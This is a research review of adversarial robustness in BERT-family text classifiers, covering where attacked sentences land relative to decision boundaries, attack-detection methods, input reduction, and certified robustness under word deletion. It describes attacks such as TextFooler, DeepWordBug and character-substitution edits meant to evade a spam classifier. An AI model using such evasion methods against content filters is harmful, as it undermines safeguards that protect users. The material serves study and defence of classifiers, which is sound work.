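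TextFooler's average of 78.4 percent on SST-2 could mean that most sentences ended near that figure, or that half ended at 57 percent and half at almost 100. Yang and colleagues do not report the spread, so the share of sentences that landed close to the boundary is unknown.

They also trained models with label smoothing, which lowers the confidence that a model aims for on its training examples. With a smoothing factor α and K classes, the target probability for the correct label is

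1 − α + α/K

With an α of 0.45 and two classes, label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct label from 100 to 77.5 percent. On SST-2, smoothing reduced the classifier's average confidence in the wrong label from 78.4 to 63.6 percent under TextFooler and from 98.8 to 76.4 percent under the gradient-based attack. It also made both attacks less successful.

Smoothing compresses the whole confidence scale, so the drop in confidence does not show that the attacked sentences landed closer to the boundary. The gradient-based attack gave the smoothed model a logit gap of about 1.17 in favor of the wrong label, almost equal to the training target of 1.24 for the correct label, while TextFooler reached only 0.56. A confidence of 76 percent is therefore deep inside the wrong class for the smoothed model, whereas the ordinary model's 78 percent under TextFooler is well short of its training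 target.

Two smaller relatives of BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, both averaged 76.3 percent under TextFooler on SST-2. Large language models used as classifiers might behave differently. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. They proved that the amount of change a simplified transformer can tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of the size of its attention heads. They also report broadly consistent results for 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters. But their theory covers changes to the task, not to the wording of a sentence, so the result does not predict where a reworded sentence would land.

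### When another classifier gets the label right

If attacked texts end up barely past one classifier's boundary, a classifier with a slightly different boundary should label many of them correctly. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, collected texts that fooled a BERT model and gave them to a second BERT model trained on the same data with a different random seed, and therefore in a different order. They also gave the texts to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a different pre-training procedure.

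The texts came from IMDB and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI but from a wider range of sources. The attacks used random typing errors, synonyms, or paraphrases made by translating a text into another language and back. The original model was wrong on every text.

| Attack | IMDB, retrained BERT (%) | IMDB, RoBERTa (%) | MultiNLI, retrained BERT (%) | MultiNLI, RoBERTa (%) |
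|---|---|---|---|---|
| typing errors | 36.6 | 86.1 | 48.5 | 71.0 |
| synonyms | 70.0 | 87.1 | 68.6 | 70.7 |
| back-translation | 18.3 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 39.0 |

Simply retraining BERT corrected about 70 percent of the mistakes caused by synonym substitutions, so most of them depended on details of one training run. This would be expected if the altered sentences had landed just past the boundary, but it doesn't prove that they did, because two models' boundaries could also be far apart in regions where ordinary text is rare.

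Back-translated texts fooled the second model much more often. They may have landed deeper in the wrong class, but some may also have changed in meaning. One paraphrase of a favourable review opened with "Why don't you have two misfits", which no longer reads like a description of a film.

TextFooler's results show a similar difference between datasets. When Jin and colleagues gave a recurrent and a convolutional network the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, the two networks labelled 85.1 and 84.1 percent of them correctly. On SNLI, two other networks labelled only 58.2 and 54.6 percent correctly. SNLI's short sentences leave less room for harmless changes, and people gave the altered and original versions the same label 85 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for film reviews. The alterations therefore probably changed the correct label for some of the SNLI examples that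 several classifiers appear to get wrong.

### Where the sentence started

A sentence that starts near the boundary should be easier to push across it. Datta and colleagues tested this with their difficulty score, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. On Yelp reviews, the score correlated at −0.4 with resistance to changes in the text and at 0.35 with the success rate of random word substitutions. Both correlations have the expected sign, but if they are ordinary linear correlations, the score accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in resistance and 12 percent of the variation in success rate.

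Datta and colleagues also built test sets by altering texts with high scores, and accuracy on them fell below 50 percent. These results concern where sentences start relative to the boundary, and a sentence that is easy to flip could still land far beyond it.

Small edits to some sentences barely change the classifier's output. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT to separate spam from ordinary text messages and reached 98.75 percent accuracy. They then made a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, such as writing "netw0rk cust0mer", adding spaces and ending with "Thanks for your time." None of the messages they display changed from spam to ordinary, and most kept a high spam probability throughout.

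The only edit that changed a label corrected a mistake instead of causing one. The classifier had given a spam message a spam probability near 0, and replacing a few characters raised it to nearly 1. This shows that even mild edits can move a message far across the decision boundary.

The test provides little evidence about resistance to real attacks. Hummel and colleagues chose the edits in advance instead of searching for ones that would work, and they show only a few messages. A message can also move a long way towards the boundary while its spam probability stays near 100 percent.

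### How attacked sentences respond to masking

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, masked words to look for signs of the boundary in the representations. They started from the idea that adversarial examples lie near strongly curved parts of the boundary, where small changes have large effects. They therefore expected masking a word to shift an attacked sentence's vector more than a clean one's.

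Their experiments covered IMDB, AG News and Yelp, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, as the classifiers. They used three attacks, TextFooler, BERT-Attack (which takes replacement words from BERT) and DeepWordBug (which misspells words), for 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model. In each text, they masked 20 words one at a time and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the text's vectors before and after masking. Each vector was the average of the model's final vectors for all tokens except the special ones.

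Masking the words with the largest gradients shifted the vectors of attacked texts by 0.028 on average and those of clean texts by 0.014. Attacked texts had the larger shift in 88.9 percent of experiments. In one example, an attack changed "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" shifted the vector by 0.028, while masking "awful" in the original shifted it by 0.014.

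Doubling the cosine distance from 0.014 to 0.028 increases the turn from 9.6 to 13.6 degrees, only about 1.4 times as large.

Tuck and Verma interpret the larger shifts as instability near the decision boundary, and some theory supports this. *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023) argues that an efficient neural code should be most sensitive to small changes near the boundary between two categories, where they matter most for telling the categories apart. If fine-tuned encoders follow this principle, their vectors should shift more near the boundary, though masking a whole word may not be a small change.

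The choice of masked words made almost no difference. Masking random words shifted attacked texts by 0.026 on average and clean ones by 0.013. The average ratio was 1.88, compared with 1.93 for masking the words with the largest gradients. Random masking sometimes hits a replaced word, especially in short news items, but masking 20 words covers less than a tenth of an average IMDB review. The attack therefore seems to make the whole text more sensitive, not only the words it changed.

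Being close to the boundary could have this effect, but so could anything else that makes the text unusual. DeepWordBug fills texts with misspellings, and synonym attacks tend to introduce rarer words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) found strong evidence that replaced words and their substitutes differ in how often they appear in the training data. In an English word count that Liu and colleagues cite, "terrible" appears 8.6 million times and "horrific" 1.0 million times.

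Failed attacks would have helped to separate these explanations, but Tuck and Verma excluded them. Failed attacks contain the same kinds of misspellings and rare words but keep their original label. If masking shifted their vectors just as much, the editing would explain the shift better than crossing the boundary would. Clean texts that the classifier labels with low confidence would also be a useful comparison, because they are probably near the boundary without any editing.

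A text's vector can shift a lot and still be far from the boundary, because it may move mostly parallel to the boundary, as FinBERT's representations did under paraphrasing. The averaged vector also leaves out the classification token, whose final vector the head usually uses.

The shifts are still useful for detecting attacks. Tuck and Verma trained a small recurrent network to recognise attacked texts from the importance of each masked word and the shift caused by masking it. Across the 18 combinations, the network's accuracy averaged 88.5 percent when the masked words were chosen by gradient and 77.5 percent when they were chosen at random, which left it without real importance scores.

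The detector did not always work on attacks it had not been trained on. When trained on DeepWordBug, it had an F1 score of 0.94 on that attack but only 0.65 on BERT-Attack. (F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.) Detectors trained on TextFooler scored 0.92 and 0.84 on the other two attacks. If the detector mainly recognised closeness to the boundary, the kind of attack used for training should matter less.

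### What other detectors measure

Liu and colleagues built two detectors that compare a text's representation with those of other texts. The first estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly neighbours accumulate as one moves away from a point. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, from closest to furthest, the estimate is

−1 / average of log(r_i / r_k)

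With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is 1.4. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, it rises to 7.1, because the space immediately around the point is empty. Multiplying every distance by ten changes neither value. The detector computes one estimate for the classification token at each of BERT's 12 layers and feeds all 12 into a linear classifier.

The second detector measures the distance from a text to the nearest training example with the same predicted label. Liu and colleagues assume that an attack moves a text into another class's region without bringing it close to genuine members of that class. They combine the distances computed with four encoders.

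The detector used for comparison comes from the study of word frequencies. It replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags a text if this changes the classifier's confidence by more than a set amount. The table shows each detector's accuracy on equal numbers of attacked and clean texts, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Dataset and attack | Local dimensionality (%) | Nearest training example (%) | Word frequency (%) |
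|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, typing errors | 91.4 | 91.9 | not tested |
| IMDB, synonyms | 84.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| IMDB, back-translation | 90.9 | 95.1 | not tested |
| MultiNLI, typing errors | 73.3 | 70.2 | not tested |
| MultiNLI, synonyms | 58.5 | 63.2 | 61.3 |
| MultiNLI, back-translation | 61.5 | 68.1 | not tested |

On IMDB, attacked reviews clearly tend to lie in unusual places, but the first two detectors measure how isolated a review is from other texts, not how far it is from the boundary. In the two-dimensional example, suppose genuine negative reviews cluster around (−0.6, −0.3), which is 0.6 from the boundary on the negative side. An attacked review at (0.3, −0.975) is also 0.6 from the boundary on that side, and the classifier is 95.3 percent confident that it is negative. But it is 1.1 away from the cluster, so a detector based on distance from other texts could flag it even though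 its margin is ordinary.

The attacks on IMDB could also introduce up to 256 typing errors or 102 synonym replacements in a review. This may be why they stood out more than the attacks on MultiNLI, although Liu and colleagues also point out that MultiNLI's test examples come from different sources than its training data.

The word-frequency detector comes closer to testing position, because it checks whether swapping a few words changes the classifier's confidence. A large change could mean the text was near the boundary, where confidence changes fastest, or that the swap moved it a long way. With a one-layer head, logits avoid part of this problem, because moving a given distance towards the boundary changes the logit gap by the same amount wherever the text starts. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) uses variation in the logits to detect attacks. Tuck and Verma object that detectors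 based on a classifier's outputs often overfit to particular attacks.

Attacks that go well past the boundary are harder to detect, and *ADDMU* (2022) reports that earlier detectors perform poorly on these "far-boundary" adversarial examples. Its own detector combines uncertainty in the data with uncertainty in the model. To estimate the model's uncertainty, it classifies the same text repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the network, and measures how much the probabilities vary. The gradient-based attack on Yelp left BERT 99.2 percent confident on average in the wrong label, so a filter that flagged only low-confidence predictions would miss most such texts.

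## Removing the least important words first

Feng and colleagues deleted words in the order that should change a model's prediction least. Three neural networks kept their original answers, with about the same confidence, until only a word or two remained. This is the best-known evidence against the expectation that removing words, and with them evidence for the label, moves a sentence towards the decision boundary.

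### How input reduction works

Input reduction removes the word with the lowest gradient importance, rescores the remaining words, and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same.

To find even shorter inputs, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once. Instead of always removing the least important word, the search may remove any of the k least important, where an input of L words has

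k = max(1, min(5, L − 3))

An eight-word question therefore has five candidate deletions, and a four-word question has one.

Feng and colleagues tested three tasks, each with a recurrent network that predates BERT. For SQuAD, the network DrQA marks the answer in a passage by choosing a start and an end position. The positions act as classes, so a decision boundary is where two positions score equally. For SNLI, the network BiMPM chooses between entailment, contradiction and neutral. The third task, visual question answering (VQA), consists of questions about photographs. In every task, they left the passage, premise or photograph intact. They report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the model has no second input to rely on, but give no figures for it.

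### One or two words and the same answer

The shortest versions that kept the original prediction averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence in the original answer was distributed much as it was for the full inputs, though it was slightly lower on SQuAD and SNLI and higher on VQA. For one passage about Nikola Tesla, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

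People could not do the same. Feng and colleagues took 200 correctly classified examples per task and showed the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. They also asked workers to choose between each reduced version and one of the same length made by deleting words at random.

| Task | Human accuracy, full input (%) | Human accuracy, reduced input (%) | Preferred reduced to random version (%) |
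|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

On entailment, people did worse than the 33 percent expected from guessing. They did much better on contradiction, probably because a single word can still contradict a premise. For a premise about a man adjusting dials, the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" shrank to "sleeping", which is still enough to identify the right label. Some reduced inputs therefore still make sense, although most of the SQuAD ones don't.

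### One question, word by word

A SQuAD passage about the Super Bowl says the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. Each row of the table shows a version of one question about this passage, with DrQA's confidence in the start and the end of the answer "Stanford University".

| Question | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
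| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first deletion removes "Broncos", the only word that identifies the team in the question. Confidence barely changes and stays near 0.9 through four more deletions. It falls only when "Where" is deleted, and the answer still doesn't change. This pattern doesn't fit a steady drift towards the boundary, which would have lowered confidence gradually.

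### What the procedure can show

Input reduction abandons a sequence of deletions once one changes the classifier's prediction, so the shortened sentence always keeps its original label. Among the remaining deletions, it prioritizes those expected to reduce confidence least. In the space of sentence representations, this is a search for a route that runs parallel to the decision boundary or away from it. A successful search shows that such a route exists, but not where the sentence would move if its words were removed in a different order.

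When a classifier has few classes, a very short version of a sentence would often keep the original label by chance. The hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" has seven words, and BiMPM still classified it as a contradiction when only "dancing" was left. If each of the seven words alone had an independent one-in-three chance of receiving the original label, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (2/3)⁷, or 94 percent. This calculation ignores the requirement that every intermediate version also keep the label, but the seven words can be deleted in thousands of different orders.

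Chance is a poor explanation for the SQuAD results, because a passage contains many possible answers. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) measured the effect of random deletion on SQuAD in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*. They also repeated input reduction on six question-answering datasets with BERT and XLNet, another pre-trained transformer. Average question lengths fell from between 8 and 19 tokens to between 1.05 and 2.65. In 85 percent of SQuAD cases, BERT was more confident in its answer to the reduced question than in its answer to the full one.

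Deleting random words instead, until the questions were equally short, lowered BERT's F1 score on SQuAD from 87.7 to 26.4. The questions shortened by removing the least important words first still scored 87.7, by design. Most random deletions of that length must therefore have changed the answer, so deletions that preserve it exist but are unusual.

### Overconfidence or useful fragments

Feng and colleagues attribute their results mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a network for high confidence on real questions but not for low confidence on fragments, so its confidence stays high when the input stops making sense. They compare reduced inputs to the images of pure noise that image classifiers label with near certainty. They obtained similar results with versions of DrQA saved after every pass through the training data, so overfitting late in training, which could also make a network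 overconfident, is probably not the main cause.

Feng and colleagues also found that a word's importance changes as other words are removed. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" was the most important word after one deletion and the least important after two, even though the prediction had hardly changed. They call this second-order sensitivity, because the gradient changes sharply while the output does not. It explains how removing the least important word at each step can end up removing words that ranked as important earlier.

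Longpre and colleagues dispute the role of overconfidence. Earlier work had found that pre-trained transformers were better calibrated than older networks, including on text from unfamiliar sources, yet the transformers' reduced questions were just as short as those of the older networks. This argument is incomplete because good calibration on unfamiliar articles does not guarantee good calibration on two-word fragments.

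Their evidence from transfer is stronger, and suggests that the surviving words are not accidents of one network. Two BERT models trained with different random seeds kept similar words, with an average overlap of 57 percent, compared with 14 percent for random fragments. Models also did fairly well on questions reduced by a model trained on a different dataset. On average, their scores were 47 percent of the way from the score on random fragments to the score on full questions. Feng and colleagues had found a similar result on SNLI, where a second network gave 81.3 percent of 150 reduced hypotheses the same label as the first.

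The fragments therefore seem to contain information that several networks can use, even if people can't. Overconfidence could still explain why the networks' confidence does not fall as the rest of the information disappears.

### Training a model to be unsure about fragments

Feng and colleagues' remedy was to fine-tune each network on its own reduced inputs. The training maximises

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

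The first sum runs over ordinary examples x with correct labels y and rewards confidence in those labels. The second runs over reduced examples x̃ and rewards entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all classes are equally likely. λ sets the balance between the two sums.

With two classes, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 50 percent, which is exactly on the decision boundary. With three, it is highest where all three logits are equal, so a point on the border between only two classes does not maximize it. The training therefore pushes the encoder to map fragments to where all the classes meet, while keeping complete sentences well inside their own regions. Ordinary training does not produce this drift towards the boundary.

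The pull towards the boundary depends on where a fragment starts. With two classes, a logit gap of s and a probability of p for the original label, entropy changes with s at a rate of

−s × p(1 − p)

The size of this rate is 0.22 at a gap of 1.5 and 0.14 at a gap of 3, but 0.015 at a gap of 6. The pull is therefore weakest at first on the fragments deepest inside a class, which most need to move.

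The networks still learned to be less sure, at almost no cost in accuracy.

| Task | Reduced length before (words) | Reduced length after (words) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Reduction of the question about Tesla now stopped at "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Human accuracy on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, but accuracy on entailment examples rose only from 27.66 to 32.37, and accuracy on neutral examples fell slightly. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not help, so the networks apparently had to be trained on the particular fragments that kept their labels.

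Longpre and colleagues tested whether this training hurts performance. It lowered BERT's F1 score by an average of 0.2 points on the dataset used for training and 2.7 points on other datasets. Results varied widely, and a model trained on SQuAD scored 3.1 points higher on questions with misleading sentences added to the passage. If the fragments contain useful information, teaching a model to ignore them should slightly lower its scores on unfamiliar data.

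### Removing half the words, whatever happens

Deleting a fixed amount of text avoids the built-in bias of input reduction, because the label can change. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, removed the least important half of the tokens and recorded RoBERTa's prediction, whether or not it had changed. In sentence-pair tasks such as QQP and MRPC, where the model judges whether two texts are paraphrases, they shortened only one of the two.

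| Dataset | Label unchanged (%) | Confidence in predicted label, full input (%) | Confidence in predicted label, half removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 69.4 | 98.3 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 72.7 | 98.4 | 94.0 |
| QQP | 80.4 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| MRPC | 76.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| SST-2 | 82.5 | 99.8 | 99.3 |

Between 17 and 31 percent of the labels changed, so even removing the least important words first often moves an input across the boundary. But few of the shortened inputs can have ended up near it. On SST-2, the reported average confidence after shortening was 99.3 percent. Even if every sentence that kept its label had 100 percent confidence, those that changed label must have averaged at least 96 percent confidence in the new one, so they had moved from deep inside one class to deep inside the other.

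Removing the least important words first reduced one negative review, "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise", to "a–n won do to franchise." RoBERTa classified both versions as negative with 99.96 percent confidence. Crowd workers judged 86 percent of a sample of such shortened texts incomprehensible.

Calibrating the network with label smoothing or temperature scaling did not fix this, and the share of unchanged labels on MultiNLI stayed almost the same. This was expected for temperature scaling, which cannot change a label. Entropy training worked much better. Gupta and colleagues also tried adding an extra class called "invalid", which gives damaged inputs their own region instead of placing them where the existing classes meet. This network recognised 95 to 99.8 percent of damaged inputs and lost at most 1.9 points of accuracy on intact ones.

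However, the network had to train on the right kind of damage. After training only on sentences with their words in alphabetical order, it recognised 99.7 percent of such sentences as invalid, but only 29 percent of sentences with half their tokens missing. The "invalid" region evidently covers the kinds of damage in the training data, while other fragments still fall into the ordinary classes.

### Proving that deletion never raises confidence

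Neither beam search nor a fixed deletion rate covers every way of shortening a text. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, tried to prove a property for all of them at once. If ŷ is the label predicted for the full input x, their requirement is

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every shortened version x′

The requirement is only that confidence not end up higher than it began, which is weaker than requiring it to fall steadily. The experiments involved deleting words from the premise in natural language inference, the task behind SNLI and MultiNLI. The network, a decomposable attention model, compares the words of the two sentences and adds up the results. For a fifth of the SNLI test pairs, a beam search could delete at least 78 percent of the premise without lowering confidence.

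The proofs use interval bound propagation, which other researchers have used to certify synonym replacements. It works for deletion because of two properties of the network. First, attention takes a weighted average of word vectors, so whichever words remain, each coordinate of the average stays between the smallest and largest values among the original words. Second, the network then adds up contributions that are always positive, so deleting words can only shrink the sum. For example, if three words contribute 2, 3 and 5 to one coordinate, the total is 10, and deleting one or two of them leaves a total between 2 and 8. The method carries these ranges through the remaining layers to get an upper limit on confidence.

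The table shows the share of pairs that the network classifies correctly and for which no deletion raises confidence. The proofs give a lower limit on this share, and a beam search for counterexamples gives an upper limit.

| Training and dataset | Accuracy (%) | Lower limit (%) | Upper limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, SNLI | 77.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| entropy regularisation, SNLI | 77.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
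| on the interval bounds, SNLI | 75.5 | 18.4 | 19.3 |
| ordinary, MultiNLI | 60.0 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| entropy regularisation, MultiNLI | 60.7 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| on the interval bounds, MultiNLI | 45.0 | 17.4 | 19.1 |

The search found a deletion that raised confidence for about 96 percent of the SNLI pairs that the ordinarily trained network had classified correctly. The two limits are nearly equal, so loose bounds don't explain this result. Training on the bounds helped, but it lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 15 points.

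The network that was easiest to verify did not necessarily meet the requirement most often. Welbl and colleagues could check every deletion for SNLI inputs of up to 12 tokens. The network trained on the bounds met the requirement for 20.7 percent of these inputs. A network trained on harmful deletions found by beam search met it for 31.9 percent, although the bounds could prove this for only 5.1 percent.

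A network can fail the requirement without being faulty. Even a bag-of-words model fails it whenever a sentence contains a word that counts against the predicted label, because deleting that word rightly raises confidence. "Neutral" pairs are also a problem, because removing information from the premise gives a model more reason to answer that the hypothesis neither follows nor is ruled out. The 96 percent figure shows that confidence does not fall under every deletion, but it probably includes both sensible and senseless increases.

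*Text-CRS* (2023) certifies the opposite, that a label stays the same when an attacker deletes up to a given number of words. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends such guarantees by adjusting its deletion rate to the length of the text. Both use randomised smoothing, which bases the prediction on many randomly altered copies of the input. An unchanged label is desirable if the deleted words are unimportant, but it is a fault if they include an important word such as "Broncos".

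It is also unclear what a model should do with a fragment that no one would write. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* by replacing words in SQuAD questions instead of deleting them. They looked for altered questions that the passage could not answer. Although BERT had been trained to decline such questions, with a large enough search they found a replacement that raised its confidence in the old answer for up to 95 percent of the questions tested. Some of the altered questions made no sense or still had the same answer, but most of the vulnerable questions also had a well-formed counterexample. A model can therefore remain confident when a question loses essential information, even if the text looks normal.

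### Deletion in current language models

Exact repeats of input reduction on current language models seem scarce. The closest is *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026), which shortened the worked examples in a prompt that asks a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. The procedure deletes chunks of text, keeps each deletion that leaves the output unchanged, and moves on to smaller chunks. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, it removed 65.3 percent of the characters on average, ranging from 38.4 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models generally tolerated more deletion.

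The procedure removed the prose and left mostly labels and formulas, so these fragments are less mysterious than "did". The comparison with Feng and colleagues is also loose because the procedure left the actual requests intact, and the test used only one prompt and two pairs of requests and recorded whether the output changed but not the model's confidence. The procedure is designed to keep the output the same, so it has the same bias towards sequences of deletions that preserve it.

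In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) instead deleted text on a fixed schedule. They gave 50 programming problems to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing a tenth of each description at each of ten steps. They report that with 90 percent of the text gone, the models' programs still passed the original tests about 85 percent of the time. When a neutral word replaced the descriptive function name, the pass rate was about 65 percent, and most of the drop came after 80 percent of the words were gone.

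It is unclear how much text was deleted, because the paper also describes each step as removing a tenth of the remaining tokens, which would leave 35 percent of the text after ten steps. The problems are also public, so a model may recognise one from its name and reproduce a known solution. Even so, the late collapse resembles what happened with the Broncos question, where the answer stayed the same while one cue remained.

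For classification, the most informative recent test is by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They deleted every noun from both sentences of pairs in MultiNLI and ANLI, a similar dataset for which annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models. They report how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before deletion − chance)

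RoBERTa's 72 percent on MultiNLI, for example, means that its accuracy fell from 87.8 to about 73 percent, where guessing would give 33.

| Model | R without nouns, MultiNLI (%) | R without nouns, ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 |

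The same deletion can therefore preserve most predictions on one dataset and remove most of the advantage on another. Model size made little difference, since the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 kept almost as much on MultiNLI as the 32-billion version.

Deletion also pushed many inputs towards the same label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52 percent of the intact MultiNLI pairs and to 87 percent of the pairs with their nouns deleted. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score, which amounts to shifting the decision boundary. Without the correction, DeepSeek's R would have been 22 percent instead of 49. Many of the shortened pairs had evidently crossed the original boundary in the same direction but stayed in roughly the right order relative to one another.

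To find out why MultiNLI labels survive word deletion so well, the researchers built 368 new pairs from text written after 1 September 2026, which no model could have seen in training. Some pairs imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its known clues to the label, such as negation in contradictions. When the researchers deleted nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the others. When they deleted function words such as "not" instead, the advantage reversed. On these pairs, at least, a label survives deletion because the words that reveal it remain.

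## Removing the most important words first

Removing the most important words first, the opposite of Feng and colleagues' input reduction, should be the most likely way to move a sentence towards the decision boundary. Even so, many sentences never cross it, and some move towards it and then away again.

### Masking until the label changes

Crothers and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets: SST-2, tweets about climate change, and two for detecting toxic comments (Wikipedia Toxic Comments and Civil Comments). The classifiers came from TCAB, a public collection of models and successful attacks on them. For each text, the researchers ranked the tokens by integrated gradients, replaced the top one with the placeholder for unknown words, and continued down the list until the predicted label changed. They used 200 texts for each pairing of model and dataset, 1,600 in total.

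If text k has N_k tokens and its label changes after C_k masks, the score for K texts is

fidelity = 1 − (1/K) Σ C_k / N_k

A 12-token sentence whose label changes after three masks contributes 0.75. A text whose label never changes counts as fully masked and contributes 0. Crothers and colleagues report the score as a percentage. Researchers usually take a high value as a sign that the ranking found the words the model relies on, and some have also used it to decide which of two models is easier to interpret.

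### Drifting without crossing

BERT keeps labeling the film review fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive as words are removed, so the fragment contributes nothing to BERT's fidelity on SST-2. Its distance from the decision boundary still changes. The table converts each confidence into a logit gap, which is proportional to that distance.

| Words masked | Confidence in "positive" (%) | Logit gap | Share of original distance left (%) |
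|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1 | 4.70 | 100 |
| beautiful | 97.6 | 3.71 | 79 |
| + images | 96.4 | 3.29 | 70 |
| + solemn | 71.7 | 0.93 | 20 |
| + the | 86.0 | 1.82 | 39 |
| + and | 94.8 | 2.90 | 62 |

The first two masks move the fragment almost a third of the way to the boundary, while confidence falls by only 2.7 points. The third mask alone moves it another half of the original distance, still short of the boundary. Masking "the" and "and", which carry no sentiment, then moves it back to 62 percent of its starting distance.

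Fidelity counts only boundary crossings, so it doesn't measure this drift. Confidence-based scores miss much of it at the start, because softmax is nearly flat there. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) similarly warns that if a model's outputs are all close to 0 or 1, masking even important features barely changes them.

The drop in confidence also depends on how many words are masked. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tests BERT and related models on film reviews by masking the five most influential words and recording the average drop in confidence. For the fragment above, the drop is 27.4 points with three words masked but only 4.3 with five.

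### Texts whose label never changes

On SST-2, about a third of the sentences kept their label no matter how many words Crothers and colleagues masked. The last column of the table, calculated from the two columns before it, estimates how much of a text they had masked when its label changed, excluding texts whose label never changed. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes.

| Dataset and model | Macro F1 (%) | Fidelity (%) | Label never changed (%) | Tokens masked at the change (%) |
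|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0 | 24 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 | 29 |
| Wikipedia, BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 67 |
| Wikipedia, RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0 | 16 |
| Civil Comments, BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 14 |
| Civil Comments, RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0 | 17 |
| climate tweets, BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5 | 28 |
| climate tweets, RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0 | 16 |

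When RoBERTa classified Wikipedia comments, 86 percent of the labels never changed, and the others changed after about 16 percent of the tokens were masked. Its fidelity score of 11.8 counts the comments that never changed as fully masked. Crothers and colleagues therefore mislead when they interpret the score to mean that 88.2 percent of a comment's tokens must be masked before its label changes. In seven of the eight rows, the labels that changed did so fairly early on average, so a low score mostly reflects how many texts never crossed the boundary rather than how slowly the others approached it.

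BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate on the Wikipedia comments, yet 9 percent of labels never changed with one model and 86 percent never changed with the other as words were masked. The class "not toxic" probably explains much of this, because it is defined by the absence of toxicity. It contains 90.84 percent of the Wikipedia comments in the TCAB validation set. An insult is evidence that a comment is toxic, but no particular word makes a comment inoffensive, so masking words in a polite comment should not make it abusive. A good classifier would change its label for the toxic comments once the insults were masked, and for hardly any others.

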